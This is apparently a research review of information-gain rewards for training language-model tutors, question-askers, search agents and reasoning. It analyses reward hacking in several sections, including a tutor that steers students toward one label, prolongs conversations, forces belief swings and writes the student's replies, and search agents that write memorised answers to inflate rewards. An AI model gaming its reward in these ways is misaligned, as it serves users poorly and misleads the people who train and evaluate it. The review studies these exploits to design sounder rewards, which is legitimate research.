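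Gemma 7B reads a transcript and gives a judgment instead of carrying out this calculation. Wan and colleagues allow for that by letting any function from conversations to beliefs replace Bayes' rule. But a transcript in which the teacher keeps proposing hands-on activities and the student politely goes along may look very much like a lesson with a hands-on student.

### The six rewards

Let $x^*$ be the student's true style and $n$ the number of styles. The table gives each reward for three turns, in bits where the formula has a logarithm. The opening question is the turn just described. In the idle turn after it, the belief stays at 90 percent for stories. The last column repeats the opening question for a student who prefers hands-on activities but whom the classifier has mislabeled.

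| Reward | Formula | Opening question | Idle turn | Student misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acc | $b_t(x^*) - 1/n$ | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| DiffAcc | $b_t(x^*) - b_{t-1}(x^*)$ | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| DiffLogAcc | $\log_2 b_t(x^*) - \log_2 b_{t-1}(x^*)$ | 0.85 | 0 | −2.32 |
| Ent | $\log_2 n - H(b_t)$ | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DiffEnt | $H(b_{t-1}) - H(b_t)$ | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| InfoGain | $\sum_x b_t(x)\log_2\frac{b_t(x)}{b_{t-1}(x)}$ | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |

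Acc, DiffAcc and DiffLogAcc are grounded. Acc and Ent reward the level of the belief at every turn. The rewards whose names begin with "Diff" are potential-based, so they reward only the change in belief. The constants in Acc and Ent give an even belief a reward of zero.

The table leaves out discounting. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the potential-based rewards over $T$ turns, starting from an even belief, add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(b_T)$, so extra turns that don't change the classifier's belief shrink the total.

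### Personalization and conversation quality

Wan and colleagues had Gemini, a much larger Google model, compare pairs of conversations, one from a CURIO teacher and one from a baseline trained with multi-turn RLHF alone. Gemini judged which teacher had adapted better to the student's true preference and, separately, which conversation was better overall. These are the shares that the grounded rewards won in the July 2025 revision of the paper, whose figures differ from those in the April version.

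| Reward | Wins on personalization | Wins on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Acc | 92.09% | 12.66% |
| DiffLogAcc | 75.95% | 54.43% |
| DiffAcc | 57.28% | 28.16% |

InfoGain won only 6.96 percent of the comparisons on personalization.

The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version describes these gains as coming ["all while maintaining conversation quality"]. In the tutoring task, that is true only of DiffLogAcc among the three rewards. Acc came out far ahead on personalization but lost about seven in eight quality comparisons. DiffAcc lost more than seven in ten, although it is both grounded and potential-based.

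Even the DiffLogAcc result is closer to a draw than to a win, although the project page calls its quality significantly higher than the baseline's. All seven percentages above correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 316, so each probably comes from 316 judgments. If so, DiffLogAcc won 172 on quality and failed to win 144. Two equally good teachers would produce a gap at least that wide more than one time in ten.

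The baseline was also weak on personalization. Its only reward came from a reward model whose scores did not depend on which student was being taught, and it converged on a style that the project page calls "role-playing video". No student in the data preferred that style, but the reward model scored it highly. The personalization win rates therefore compare CURIO with a teacher that was exploiting this reward model.

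### Longer conversations

The teachers trained on Acc and Ent prolonged their conversations. Both rewards depend on the level of the belief, so they encourage longer episodes, as the per-turn certainty reward does in the four-box problem.

The teacher can earn more reward by prolonging the conversation even when the classifier is right at every turn, so freezing the classifier doesn't prevent this exploit. Grounding the reward doesn't prevent it either, since Acc already checks the belief against the student's true style at every turn. Rewarding the change in Acc instead of its level removes the incentive.

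This probably explains some of Acc's poor quality scores. It also makes Acc's 92 percent on personalization harder to interpret, because a longer conversation gives the teacher more chances to use the student's preferred style and the judge more chances to notice it. Gemini's preference therefore doesn't show whether the teacher adapts better or only for longer.

InfoGain is the divergence formula, whose total has no cap. The teacher trained on it learned to force sharp swings in the classifier's belief. Moving the belief from 90 percent stories to 90 percent hands-on earns 2.54 bits, and moving it back earns another 2.54, while a genuine opening question earns 0.53. A student whose apparent preference keeps reversing is hard to teach consistently, which fits the 7 percent win rate.

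### Steering the student

The entropy rewards produced what Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior". The teacher steered the lesson so that the classifier labeled every student as the same type, regardless of the student's actual type. In the example on the project page, the teacher insists on hands-on activities even though the student has said it likes stories. These teachers did very well with students of one type and badly with the other.

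Ent and DiffEnt both led to this, so rewarding differences did not prevent it. The last column of the table shows why. An entropy reward is 0.53 bits for a belief held with 90 percent confidence, whether the belief is right or wrong. Asking the student and steering the student therefore earn the same reward, and small advantages decide between them. Steering has at least two: the teacher needs to master only one style of lesson, and it does not have to rely on the student giving a clear answer.

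Silva read the example dialogues and found that the simulated student tended to agree with whatever the teacher suggested, which made it easy to steer. The student behaves much like the attendant in the four-box example, who says yes to everything, except that here the teacher learned through training to exploit the agreement. In some conversations the teacher even wrote the student's lines itself.

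Freezing the classifier could not prevent any of this, because a steered transcript is a misleading input, and a frozen classifier misclassifies it the same way every time. The classifier's larger size, 7B parameters to the teacher's 2B, did not help either, and the teacher had a long training run to discover what worked against a classifier that never changed.

Grounding the reward in the student's true style works here, as it did against the leading question in the four-box problem. If half the students prefer each style and the teacher always pushes the belief to 90 percent hands-on, its average reward is zero under DiffAcc and −0.74 bits under DiffLogAcc. An honest question earns 0.40 under DiffAcc and 0.85 bits under DiffLogAcc with either kind of student.

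The two grounded rewards differ when one learning style is more common, which is the situation that originally worried Wan and colleagues. Suppose 70 percent of students prefer hands-on lessons but the classifier still starts from an even belief. A teacher that always steers the belief to 90 percent hands-on earns an average of 0.16 under DiffAcc, and more if it pushes the belief higher. Under DiffLogAcc, the same policy loses an average of 0.10 bits, and the loss grows as the belief rises further. This is a reason to prefer the logarithm, though it is unclear whether it helps explain DiffLogAcc's better quality scores.

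Grounding the reward requires knowing each student's true type. The researchers knew it because their students were simulated and each was assigned a type. For real users, it would have to come from a survey or an annotator, and the possible types would have to be listed beforehand. Silva notes that this requirement doesn't fit the paper's aim of personalizing without data collected from each user in advance. The tutoring task also has only two types of student, so a teacher that treats everyone the same way is right about half the time. Its average score doesn't show how badly it serves the other half, but the paper also breaks the results down by type.

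Real students' preferences can also change, whereas CURIO assumes that a student's type stays fixed throughout the conversation. A teacher might talk a student who came for stories into hands-on activities, and the student might end up sincerely preferring them. The classifier's final belief would then be correct because the teacher changed the student's preference. That belief would still count as an error if the student's type was recorded before the lesson, but the teacher would be rewarded for it if the type was determined by asking the student afterward.

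All of these exploits fall under misleading inputs or a faulty formula. Scorer drift could not occur because nothing updated the classifier. Wan and colleagues did not train a second teacher against a classifier that learned alongside it, so their experiment gives no estimate of how much exploitation freezing avoided.

### An entropy reward that worked

The same method gave better results in a second task, Exercise Recommendation. The model acts as a health adviser that talks with a simulated user and then recommends a fitness strategy. The right strategy depends on the user's profile, which includes attributes such as age, personality and injuries. The adviser receives its task reward only if it recommends the right strategy.

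Before reinforcement learning, the adviser succeeded in 54 percent of cases. Multi-turn RLHF raised this to 68.5 percent, and the best CURIO reward raised it to 87.5 percent, according to the project page. Wan and colleagues suggest that the baseline memorized links between superficial details of the training users and particular strategies, while the CURIO advisers learned to ask questions that also worked on new users. Success means matching a known answer, so the results don't depend on a model's rating of the conversation.

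DiffEnt, which led to controlling behavior in the tutoring task, reached about 84 percent in this one, most likely because the task reward was itself grounded. An adviser that led the classifier to the wrong profile would gain the entropy reward but lose the task reward for a bad recommendation. In the tutoring task, the reward model didn't account for the student's type, so steering the student didn't lower the teacher's task reward. It is also harder to talk someone out of a fact such as their age than out of a preference for stories. An ungrounded curiosity reward may therefore be tolerable when another part of the training checks the answer.

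### Later work with simulated and real users

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, encountered a similar exploit with a scorer that was not frozen. Their model asks clarifying questions on behalf of an agent that handles customer requests, such as changes to a retail order. The reward is the rise in the log-probability of the user's true goal, averaged over the words of the goal so that long goals don't count for more. The model being trained computes this probability itself, with stop-gradient applied.

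The reward is grounded and counts only the change, so it has both of the protections that helped the tutor, but it could still be exploited through the simulated user. If that user reveals the goal in reply to any question, a vague question earns as much as a good one. No choice of scorer would have solved this, because the belief really had improved. Deng and colleagues instead changed the simulated user so that it gives out information only when the question is specific and relevant.

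With the strict simulator, a clarifier built on the small model Qwen3-1.7B raised the agent's success rate from 16.5 to 18.3 percent on 115 retail tasks. On 50 airline tasks, a domain the clarifier had not trained on, the rate rose from 14.3 to 17.3 percent. Each gain amounts to one or two tasks. The average gain across five agents was 3.7 percent.

Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding the log-probability after the answer without subtracting the log-probability before it. Average success fell to 12.8 percent, compared with 17.8 percent for the full reward. This drop is hard to read as further support for difference rewards, because their training method compares several candidate questions asked at the same point in the same conversation. The subtracted term is identical for all of them, so it cancels when the group's average is subtracted. The gap must have another source, perhaps how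 the variant scored a decision not to ask, or chance. Subtracting the earlier log-probability does matter for the tutor, because its rewards add up over a conversation whose length it can influence.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) again uses a frozen scorer, combined with a grounded difference reward. Each clarifying question earns the amount by which the user's reply raises a frozen reference model's support for the true answer. The simulated user is also fixed and has access to the real intent. A separate bonus depends on whether the original request was ambiguous, so the model is also trained on when to ask. An information reward alone can't train this well, because a reply may add some support for the answer even when the request was already clear enough to act on.

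The health-coaching system in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses an ungrounded reward instead. It classifies users by health literacy and by confidence in their own abilities, and adds a bonus of $\max\{0, H(b_{t-1}) - H(b_t)\}$ when its belief $b_t$ about the user's type becomes more certain. This is DiffEnt with the losses clipped to zero, so a coach could in principle earn it by steering users toward one type, or by lowering the classifier's certainty and then raising it again. The design limits the damage by keeping the bonus small and applying it only to early turns. The bonus also adds to the rewards for user satisfaction and correct use of tools rather than replacing them, and the belief draws partly on survey answers, which the coach cannot influence during the conversation.

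## Search and question-asking agents: own beliefs against a frozen reference

The tutoring experiment included no live scorer for comparison, but researchers have used both live and frozen scorers to train agents that search for documents or ask questions. They know the correct answer during training and reward each turn by how much it raises the probability a language model assigns to that answer. The model that assigns this probability is either the network being trained (a live scorer) or a frozen copy.

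### Twenty Questions with a live scorer

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, introduced Delta Belief-RL and used it to train two small Qwen3 models to play Twenty Questions. A larger Qwen3 model knows the secret word and answers yes or no. After each answer, the researchers give the questioner the words "Is the secret" and read off the probability $b_t$ that it assigns to the secret word as the continuation. The reward for the turn is

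$$r_t = r_{\text{end}} + \lambda\max(\log b_t - \log b_{t-1},\,0) + r_{\text{pen}}.$$

The first term gives 2 points to every turn of a game that the agent wins. The middle term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the gain in log-probability, with any decrease counted as zero. The last term subtracts 0.05 points for each turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. GRPO then compares each turn with the same turn in 15 other games about the same word. The log-probabilities come from the questioner as it is being trained, and, as usual in GRPO, no gradient flows through the reward.

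Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned both models on example games. They then used 433 words that appeared in neither run's training data to compare Delta Belief-RL with training on the game's outcome.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome-only training | Delta Belief-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

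An appendix table gives 35.7 percent for the larger model, but the gap is wide with either figure. The improvement also carried over to other tasks. On a murder mystery in which the agent questions an oracle about five suspects, the 4B model beat outcome-only training by 28.5 points. A policy that had only learned to inflate its own belief reward would be unlikely to improve on other tasks.

The success rates may still be slightly too high. In both published games about the word "honeycrisp", the agent wins with a question that lists honeycrisp along with other apples, which the answering model counts as a correct guess. An agent can exploit this by listing several candidates in one question. The loophole is in the task reward, so the outcome-only agent could also have used it, and a frozen scorer would not close it.

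Auzina and colleagues also report that the trained 4B model's belief in the secret word rises faster over a game than the outcome-only model's does. This is weaker evidence of better questions, because each trained model's belief is apparently computed with its own weights. Training could instead have made the model assign the secret word a higher probability after the same questions and answers. At 1.7B, the trained models' belief curves stayed close to the baseline's, although Delta Belief-RL raised success from 10.0 to 24.8 percent. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by scoring the same transcripts with the starting checkpoint. Before training, they did a similar test in which Qwen3 models scored games played by DeepSeek-V3.2, and found that belief rose more in successful games.

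### The weight of the belief reward

The best results came with $\lambda = 0.1$, and training collapsed at 0.5 and above. The change in log-probability ranged from about −22 to 24 in a single turn. The largest rise adds 2.4 points to the reward at $\lambda = 0.1$, slightly more than a win does, and 12 points at 0.5. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a larger $\lambda$ makes the updates depend more on changes in belief and less on winning, without making them larger overall.

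The collapse may have happened because the policy was exploiting the belief reward, perhaps through the clipping loophole described earlier, or because the belief reward was too noisy to learn from without a strong outcome reward. A rising belief reward during the collapse would suggest exploitation, while a flat or falling one would suggest noise.

In another experiment, Auzina and colleagues tried a lagged reference policy to reduce over-optimization of the reward, an idea they took from the pretraining method RLP. It did noticeably worse than clipping. This is weak evidence about lagging itself, because the lagged version kept its negative rewards, as did the plain live version, which also did badly. The researchers attribute both results to large, often negative rewards that swamped the outcome reward. They don't report a run that combined lagging with clipping, which would have been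 a fair test.

The usual GRPO penalty for moving away from a reference model made no noticeable difference to success during training. Drift may not have been a serious problem in this run, or the penalty, which affects beliefs only indirectly, may have barely constrained them.

### Live scorers in search agents

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, applied a similar reward to an agent that answers questions with up to ten turns of Google search. Their method, IGPO, inserts the true answer after the agent's text so far, as if the agent were about to give it, and reads off the probability of each token. For an answer of $L$ tokens $a_1,\dots,a_L$, the belief and the reward are

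$$b_t = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L}\pi_\theta(a_j \mid q, o_{\le t}, a_{<j})\Big)^{1/L}, \qquad r_t = b_t - b_{t-1},$$

where $q$ is the question, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the agent has written and retrieved, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained. The root keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. The researchers apply stop-gradient to the reward, and the final turn earns the F1 score, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the true one.

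IGPO uses the change in probability, while Delta Belief-RL uses the change in log probability. Under IGPO, a search that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.02 earns 0.01, the same as one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.51. With the logarithm, the first earns 1 bit and the second about 0.03 bits. The logarithm is more sensitive to early progress, but it is unbounded, whereas IGPO's reward lies between −1 and 1.

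On seven question-answering benchmarks, IGPO raised the average F1 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 58.7, compared with 51.9 for GRPO with only the outcome reward. The 3B model gained more, from 32.3 to 47.6. When Wang and colleagues trained on information gain alone, average F1 was 52.8 for the 7B model and 34.4 for the 3B model, both slightly above outcome-only training. They conclude that the reward is "not subject to reward hacking", because an unstable reward would normally collapse quickly without an outcome reward.

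The result does rule out a severe failure, because the policy's only reward was a live model's belief, and its answers still improved on a measure that the model could not influence. It also suggests that a live scorer alone wasn't enough to cause the collapse in Twenty Questions, where the outcome still counted somewhat toward the reward. IGPO's rewards were bounded and unclipped, which may explain the difference. But milder exploitation could have gone unnoticed. At both model sizes, training on information gain alone did better than outcome-only training on the four benchmarks that require combining several facts and worse on the three that mostly require one. Wang and colleagues also cite a larger fall in the entropy of the true answer over an episode, but if they measured this with each trained policy's own probabilities, this evidence has the same weakness as the belief curves in Twenty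 Questions.

IGPO's normalization may create another loophole. Before normalization, the differences in probability telescope, so an idle turn earns nothing. IGPO then subtracts the average of all rewards in the group from every turn's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and, for each turn, sums the results from that turn to the end of the episode. If the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, an idle turn lowers the total by 0.5. If penalties for badly formatted answers push the average below zero, an idle turn raises the total. The incentive to stop or continue therefore depends on how well the other attempts went, whichever model supplies the belief.

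Later systems continued to compute rewards with the policy being trained rather than a frozen model. *A$^2$TGPO* (2026) computes its turn rewards from the policy's own likelihoods, with a stop-gradient. *IG-Search* (2026) does the same for individual search steps and adds mechanisms to prevent degenerate behavior.

### Beliefs from sampled answers

*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces InfoReasoner, which estimates the policy's belief without inserting the true answer. It samples twelve answers from the policy without the retrieved documents and twelve with them. A separate pretrained model then groups answers that mean the same thing into clusters, by checking whether each implies the other. For the question of where the band Buzzcocks formed, "Bolton" and "It was formed in Bolton, England" would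 go into one cluster. A cluster's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its sampled answers.

A designer could reward the fall in entropy across these clusters without ever needing a true answer. Hu and colleagues define this reward but don't train on it because, like the tutor's entropy rewards, it can be positive when the model becomes confidently wrong.

The reward they actually use is therefore grounded:

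$$r_t = \log p(c^* \mid \text{with documents}) - \log p(c^* \mid \text{without documents}),$$

where $c^*$ is the cluster that matches the true answer. Sampling has a drawback here, since the formula is undefined if no sampled answer is correct, and hard questions would need some minimum probability. IGPO and Delta Belief-RL avoid this problem because a language model gives some probability to any text, including an answer it would almost never produce.

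InfoReasoner averages the reward over retrievals instead of adding it up, so a long search earns no more than a short one of the same quality. With a weight of 0.6 on the information reward, a 3B model answered 34.6 percent of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 29.9 percent at a weight of zero. It scored 32.7 percent at 0.2, 31.5 at 0.4, 30.4 at 0.8 and 32.0 at 1.0. Every positive weight tested did better than zero, but the pattern is erratic enough that the peak at 0.6 could be partly luck.

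### A frozen reference on HotpotQA

*CIGPO* adapts IGPO to a smaller task and moves the belief to a frozen model. The agent receives a question from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. It has up to three turns in which to choose documents from a fixed pool, read them and answer. Reading documents $e_1,\dots,e_t$ in turn earns

$$r_t = \log p_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid q, e_1,\dots,e_t) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid q, e_1,\dots,e_{t-1}),$$

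where $y^*$ is the true answer and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen reference model from GRPO's penalty. The paper's three reasons for this choice, given earlier, include avoiding reward drift. The final answer earns its F1 score, or −2 if the output breaks the required format, for example by leaving out the answer tags. The weight of the information reward rises from 0.1 to 0.3 over 200 training steps.

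The comparison run used the same settings but with the information reward switched off. Both runs started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which scored an F1 of 0.252 and broke the format in 59 percent of cases.

| Training step | F1, outcome only | Format errors, outcome only | F1, CIGPO | Format errors, CIGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.430 | 21.1% | 0.429 | 31.5% |
| 100 | 0.033 | 90.5% | 0.432 | 4.4% |
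| 150 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.471 | 6.6% |
| 200 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.518 | 12.3% |

The two runs were level at step 50. Stopping the outcome-only run there would have given its best checkpoint, with an F1 of 0.430. The information reward improved on that F1 by about 0.09.

CIGPO's exact-match score, which counts only answers identical to the reference, fell from 0.242 at step 100 to 0.150 at step 200 while F1 kept rising. Some of the fall may reflect differences in formatting. Among all CIGPO answers that scored above 0.5, the average F1 was 0.94, so most of them probably contained exactly the right words. If so, about twice as many answers had the right words as were counted as exact matches. The policy might also have been learning to collect partial credit from the F1 reward.

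### Why outcome-only training collapsed

By the end of the outcome-only run, the model wrote garbled text in several scripts and read no documents. Every attempt received a reward of −2. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so every advantage was zero, and the logged policy-gradient loss was exactly zero. Without a gradient from the reward, the model could not recover. *CIGPO* calls this zero-advantage lock-in.

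The run failed because the reward no longer varied between attempts. This was not reward hacking, because the reward fell to its minimum, which was the correct score for useless answers.

Lock-in explains why the model stayed broken, but not why format errors rose from 21 to 90 percent between steps 50 and 100. During that time, some groups must have contained one valid attempt and one invalid one, and GRPO would have favored the valid one. Something else must have pushed the model toward errors, and the run does not isolate the cause. The training objective's small bonus for random output may have contributed, since it would still have acted on the model after the policy gradient had vanished.

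Memory limits restricted *CIGPO* to groups of two attempts per question, which made lock-in much more likely. If 90.5 percent of attempts break the format and attempts are independent, both attempts fail in 82 percent of groups, and those groups provide no gradient. With groups of 16, every attempt would fail in only 20 percent of groups. Outcome-only training with groups of 16 did not collapse in either Twenty Questions or the IGPO experiments, although these also used different tasks and models.

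The information reward helps because the agent can read different documents in two attempts that both break the format, and those attempts then receive different rewards. *CIGPO* also normalizes information rewards separately from F1 scores so that neither dominates. An early version that normalized them together and clipped information gain to ±0.5 produced correct answers only 2 percent of the time, even though its scorer was frozen. Preliminary runs on a 1.5B model were unstable with or without the information reward.

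A live scorer would also have varied the rewards within a group. Wang and colleagues designed IGPO partly to solve the same problem, and they attribute its larger gains on the 3B model to weak models more often failing every attempt in a group. *InfoPO* (2026) gives information gain more weight when the outcome rewards in a group hardly differ. The *CIGPO* paper suggests that a simpler turn-level signal might have worked as well if it varied enough.

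The rise from 0.252 to 0.518 is evidence for rewarding intermediate turns, at least in one small run, but it doesn't show whether freezing the model helps. The paper compares CIGPO with the untrained model and with outcome-only training, but does not compare it with a version that takes the belief from the live policy. Each configuration ran only once, and no run separates the effects of the information reward, its normalization and its rising weight.

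The reward was also imperfect, because attempts that broke the format earned more total information gain on average (2.97) than well-formatted wrong answers (2.10). Attempts with correct answers earned 4.06. A policy could therefore collect more information reward from a malformed attempt than from a well-formatted wrong answer if it had read more useful documents along the way. The format penalty discourages this, and the paper proposes that future work exclude malformed turns from the information reward.

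### How old should the reference be?

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested a frozen scorer on longer searches, with up to 60 tool calls per question. Their scorer is a copy of the starting policy. They froze it to keep the measurement stable and to prevent it from "becoming another learned reward model". For $\bar\ell_k$, the average log-probability per token of the true answer after $k$ calls, the basic reward is

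$$r_k = \log\frac{d_{k-1}}{d_k}, \qquad d_k = 0.1 - \bar\ell_k.$$

This rewards a call for the fraction of the remaining gap it closes. Raising $\bar\ell$ from −0.2 to −0.1 earns 0.41, while raising it from −5.1 to −5.0 earns 0.02. Because a search may only list links, with the useful evidence appearing when the agent opens one, TRACE then averages the reward over each call and the next two, giving later calls less weight.

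On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, a 4B model scored 35.6 with TRACE and 30.0 with outcome-only GRPO. A 30B model scored 42.6 with TRACE and 36.4 with GRPO. Weighting the turn reward too heavily reduced the 4B model's score to 31.1, a milder failure than the collapse in Twenty Questions. Each experiment that changed a setting used a single training run.

Tao and colleagues also replaced the starting copy with a checkpoint from step 200. The score was 36.1, so the choice between these two frozen scorers made little difference. This is some evidence that 200 steps of training didn't badly damage the model's ability to score evidence. Both copies stayed fixed while the policy trained, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the scorer changes during the run.

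In *TIPS*, Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) came closest to directly comparing live and frozen scorers. Their search agent's reward is the change in the log-probability that a "teacher", a copy of the policy, gives to any accepted answer. They varied how often they refreshed the teacher, from every update, which makes it a live scorer with stop-gradient, to every 500 updates, which makes it frozen because the run lasted 500 updates.

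Refreshing the teacher about every 200 updates gave the best results, with intervals of 100 and 250 close behind. In a run of 500 updates, an interval of 250 changes the teacher only once before the end. The fully frozen teacher did worse than these on both models tested, though it still beat outcome-only training. Xie and colleagues say that every interval from 100 to 500 beat outcome-only training. That range excludes the live teacher, and they describe very frequent refreshing as noisy. By this test, a scorer should be refreshed occasionally, with many updates between refreshes.

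They attribute this to the frozen teacher becoming stale as the policy improves. They also found that a teacher from another model family can be worse than no teacher. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.7 percent with copies of itself as the teacher, 37.3 percent with outcome-only training and 29.0 percent with Llama3.1-8B as the teacher. They conclude that the teacher's similarity to the policy matters more than its strength.

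These results measure accuracy, which can fall because of noise or staleness without any exploitation. The design also leaves little to exploit. Xie and colleagues treat the teacher's log-probability as a potential, which their proof sets to zero at the end of the episode. Under that rule, the total information reward doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the agent can't increase it by misleading the teacher. The rewards can still help the agent learn which searches were useful.

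TIPS also provides evidence against discarding losses. A "history-max" version, which ignores falls in belief, scored 35.2 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for the ordinary difference and 37.3 percent for outcome-only training. In Twenty Questions, however, Auzina and colleagues found that clipping losses worked best. The size of the losses may explain the different results. Xie and colleagues scaled the information reward to average about 0.2 per turn, whereas the largest losses in Twenty Questions would have exceeded the reward for winning.

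### What knowing the true answer already prevents

The main results so far come from different tasks, models and measures, so the sizes of the gains cannot be compared across rows.

| Method | Scorer | Measure | Outcome-only | With information reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Belief-RL, Auzina and colleagues | Live | Twenty Questions success, 4B | 24.4% | 33.7% |
| IGPO, Wang and colleagues | Live | Average F1, 7B | 51.9 | 58.7 |
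| InfoReasoner, Hu and colleagues | Live, with a separate clustering model | Average accuracy, 3B | 29.9% | 34.6% |
| *CIGPO* | Frozen | HotpotQA F1, 3B | 43.0 at best, 0 at the end | 51.8 |
| TRACE, Tao and colleagues | Frozen | BrowseComp-Plus score, 4B | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| TIPS, Xie and colleagues | Refreshed every 200 updates | Average exact match, 7B | 37.3% | 41.7% |

Both kinds of scorer improved on outcome-only training, so freezing is not necessary for a useful reward. Testing whether freezing reduces exploitation would require training the same agent with each scorer and comparing each run's information reward with an independent measure of what the agent had found. TIPS varies the scorer but compares only accuracy.

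These agents are also unlikely to reveal much exploitation, because all six rewards are grounded. If a live scorer becomes more confident in general, the reward does not rise when that confidence goes to wrong answers. To raise the reward without evidence, the policy has to raise the probability of the correct answer. On a new question, it can do that reliably only if it has already learned something about the answer.

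A policy that has memorized an answer can still earn an undeserved reward by writing it down before searching, just as the agent with the four boxes could by naming the right box in its question. In IGPO, the scorer's input includes the agent's own reasoning as well as the search results, so a remembered answer raises the probability even if the search found nothing. Freezing the scorer would not prevent this. *CIGPO* is better protected because its formula includes only the question and the documents, which the agent can choose but not write. The damage in IGPO is limited because the agent still answers correctly, and the main harm is that training gives credit to a useless search.

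Memorization also affects live and frozen scorers differently. Suppose a document raises the probability of the answer from 0.01 to 0.8 early in training, which earns 6.3 bits under log-probability gain. Later, the policy has learned the answer and gives it a probability of 0.6 before reading anything. With a live scorer, the same document now earns only 0.4 bits, because it raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.8. A frozen scorer still starts at 0.01 and gives the full 6.3 bits, so the agent keeps earning a large reward for looking up an answer it has already learned.

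## Rewarding thoughts that help predict text or images

The agents in the last section gained information from documents and answers to their questions. Researchers have applied the same kind of reward to reasoning, which adds no outside information. The model reads some text, writes a thought, and earns a reward if the thought makes a known target, such as the next word, easier to predict.

Let $x$ be what the model has read, $c$ the thought and $y$ the target. The model writes $c$ without seeing $y$, so a scorer that made perfect use of $x$ would predict $y$ no better after reading $c$. A thought earns a reward only because real scorers use $x$ imperfectly and predict better when part of the reasoning is written out. The reward therefore depends heavily on the choice of scorer, as well as on the thought.

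### RLP and its lagged baseline

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, applied this reward to pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from large amounts of ordinary text. Their method, developed mainly at the chip company NVIDIA, picks one position at random in each document. The model writes 16 separate thoughts about what comes next, and each thought earns

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x, c) - \log p_\phi(y \mid x),$$

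where $y$ is the token that actually comes next. The network being trained, with its current weights $\theta$, both writes the thought and supplies the first probability. A lagged copy with weights $\phi$ supplies the second probability, the baseline, without reading any thought. The copy starts out identical to the network and moves a thousandth of the way toward it after every update:

$$\phi \leftarrow 0.999\,\phi + 0.001\,\theta.$$

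If one of the network's weights has moved from 0.5 to 0.6, the next update moves the copy's weight from 0.5 to 0.5001.

Training applies stop-gradient to the whole reward and includes no ordinary next-token objective. For a group of $G$ thoughts with average reward $\bar r$, the advantage of thought $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\,\big(r(c_i) - \bar r\big).$$

Hatamizadeh and colleagues illustrate one step with four thoughts that earn −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3, so all four make the token harder to predict than it was for the baseline. The table adds log-probabilities that would produce these rewards and a second, weaker baseline for comparison.

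| Thought | Log-probability of the token after the thought | Reward, baseline at −1.2 | Reward, baseline at −2.2 | Advantage with either baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.33 |
| 2 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.07 |
| 3 | −1.7 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.33 |

The fourth thought has a negative reward but a positive advantage, because it did the least harm. In the illustration, one update raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.29 and the average reward from −0.55 to −0.53.

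### What the lag can protect

Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue for a baseline that follows the network slowly. A frozen baseline, they say, would fall too far behind the improving network and make gains artificially easy, while an unlagged one would shrink the reward toward zero and "invite degenerate strategies". They also say the lag prevents reward inflation, because a spurious gain disappears once the baseline catches up.

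Splitting the reward into two parts helps to test this argument:

$$r(c) = \big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, c) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\phi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first bracket measures the thought's contribution under the current weights. The second measures how much better the current network predicts the token without a thought than the lagged copy does. With a frozen baseline, the second bracket can keep growing, so even a useless thought earns a positive reward. Without any lag, the second bracket is zero, so the reward measures only the thought's contribution and shrinks toward zero only if the thoughts don't help.

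A frozen baseline can therefore inflate the reward, as the argument claims, but the inflation does not affect training. RLP computes the baseline once for each position and subtracts it from the rewards of all 16 thoughts. Subtracting the group's average reward then cancels the baseline, which is why both baselines in the table give the same advantages. A frozen baseline, an unlagged one and no baseline would all produce the same update. The lag changes only the reward curve that researchers see, so it can't prevent reward hacking, and removing it would not train the network to make its no-thought predictions worse.

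The closest thing to a test is a comparison of four decay rates on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model not yet trained to follow instructions.

| Decay | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Before RLP | 34.03 |
| 0.99 | 38.82 |
| 0.995 | 39.21 |
| 0.999 | 39.54 |
| 0.9995 | 39.20 |

Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe this as a clear peak at 0.999. But under their published algorithm, the decay should make no difference, so the gaps of up to 0.7 points probably come from chance, unless the code they ran differs from that algorithm. They did not test a frozen baseline or an unlagged one. A decay of 0.999 is also close to freezing in a short run. After 200 updates, the length of some of their other comparison runs, the starting weights still make up 82 percent of the average.

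A lagged baseline can affect training when the subtracted belief differs between attempts. It differs in the Twenty Questions experiments because each game has its own history. In RLP, only the live network's prediction after reading the thought affects training, and that prediction is vulnerable to scorer drift.

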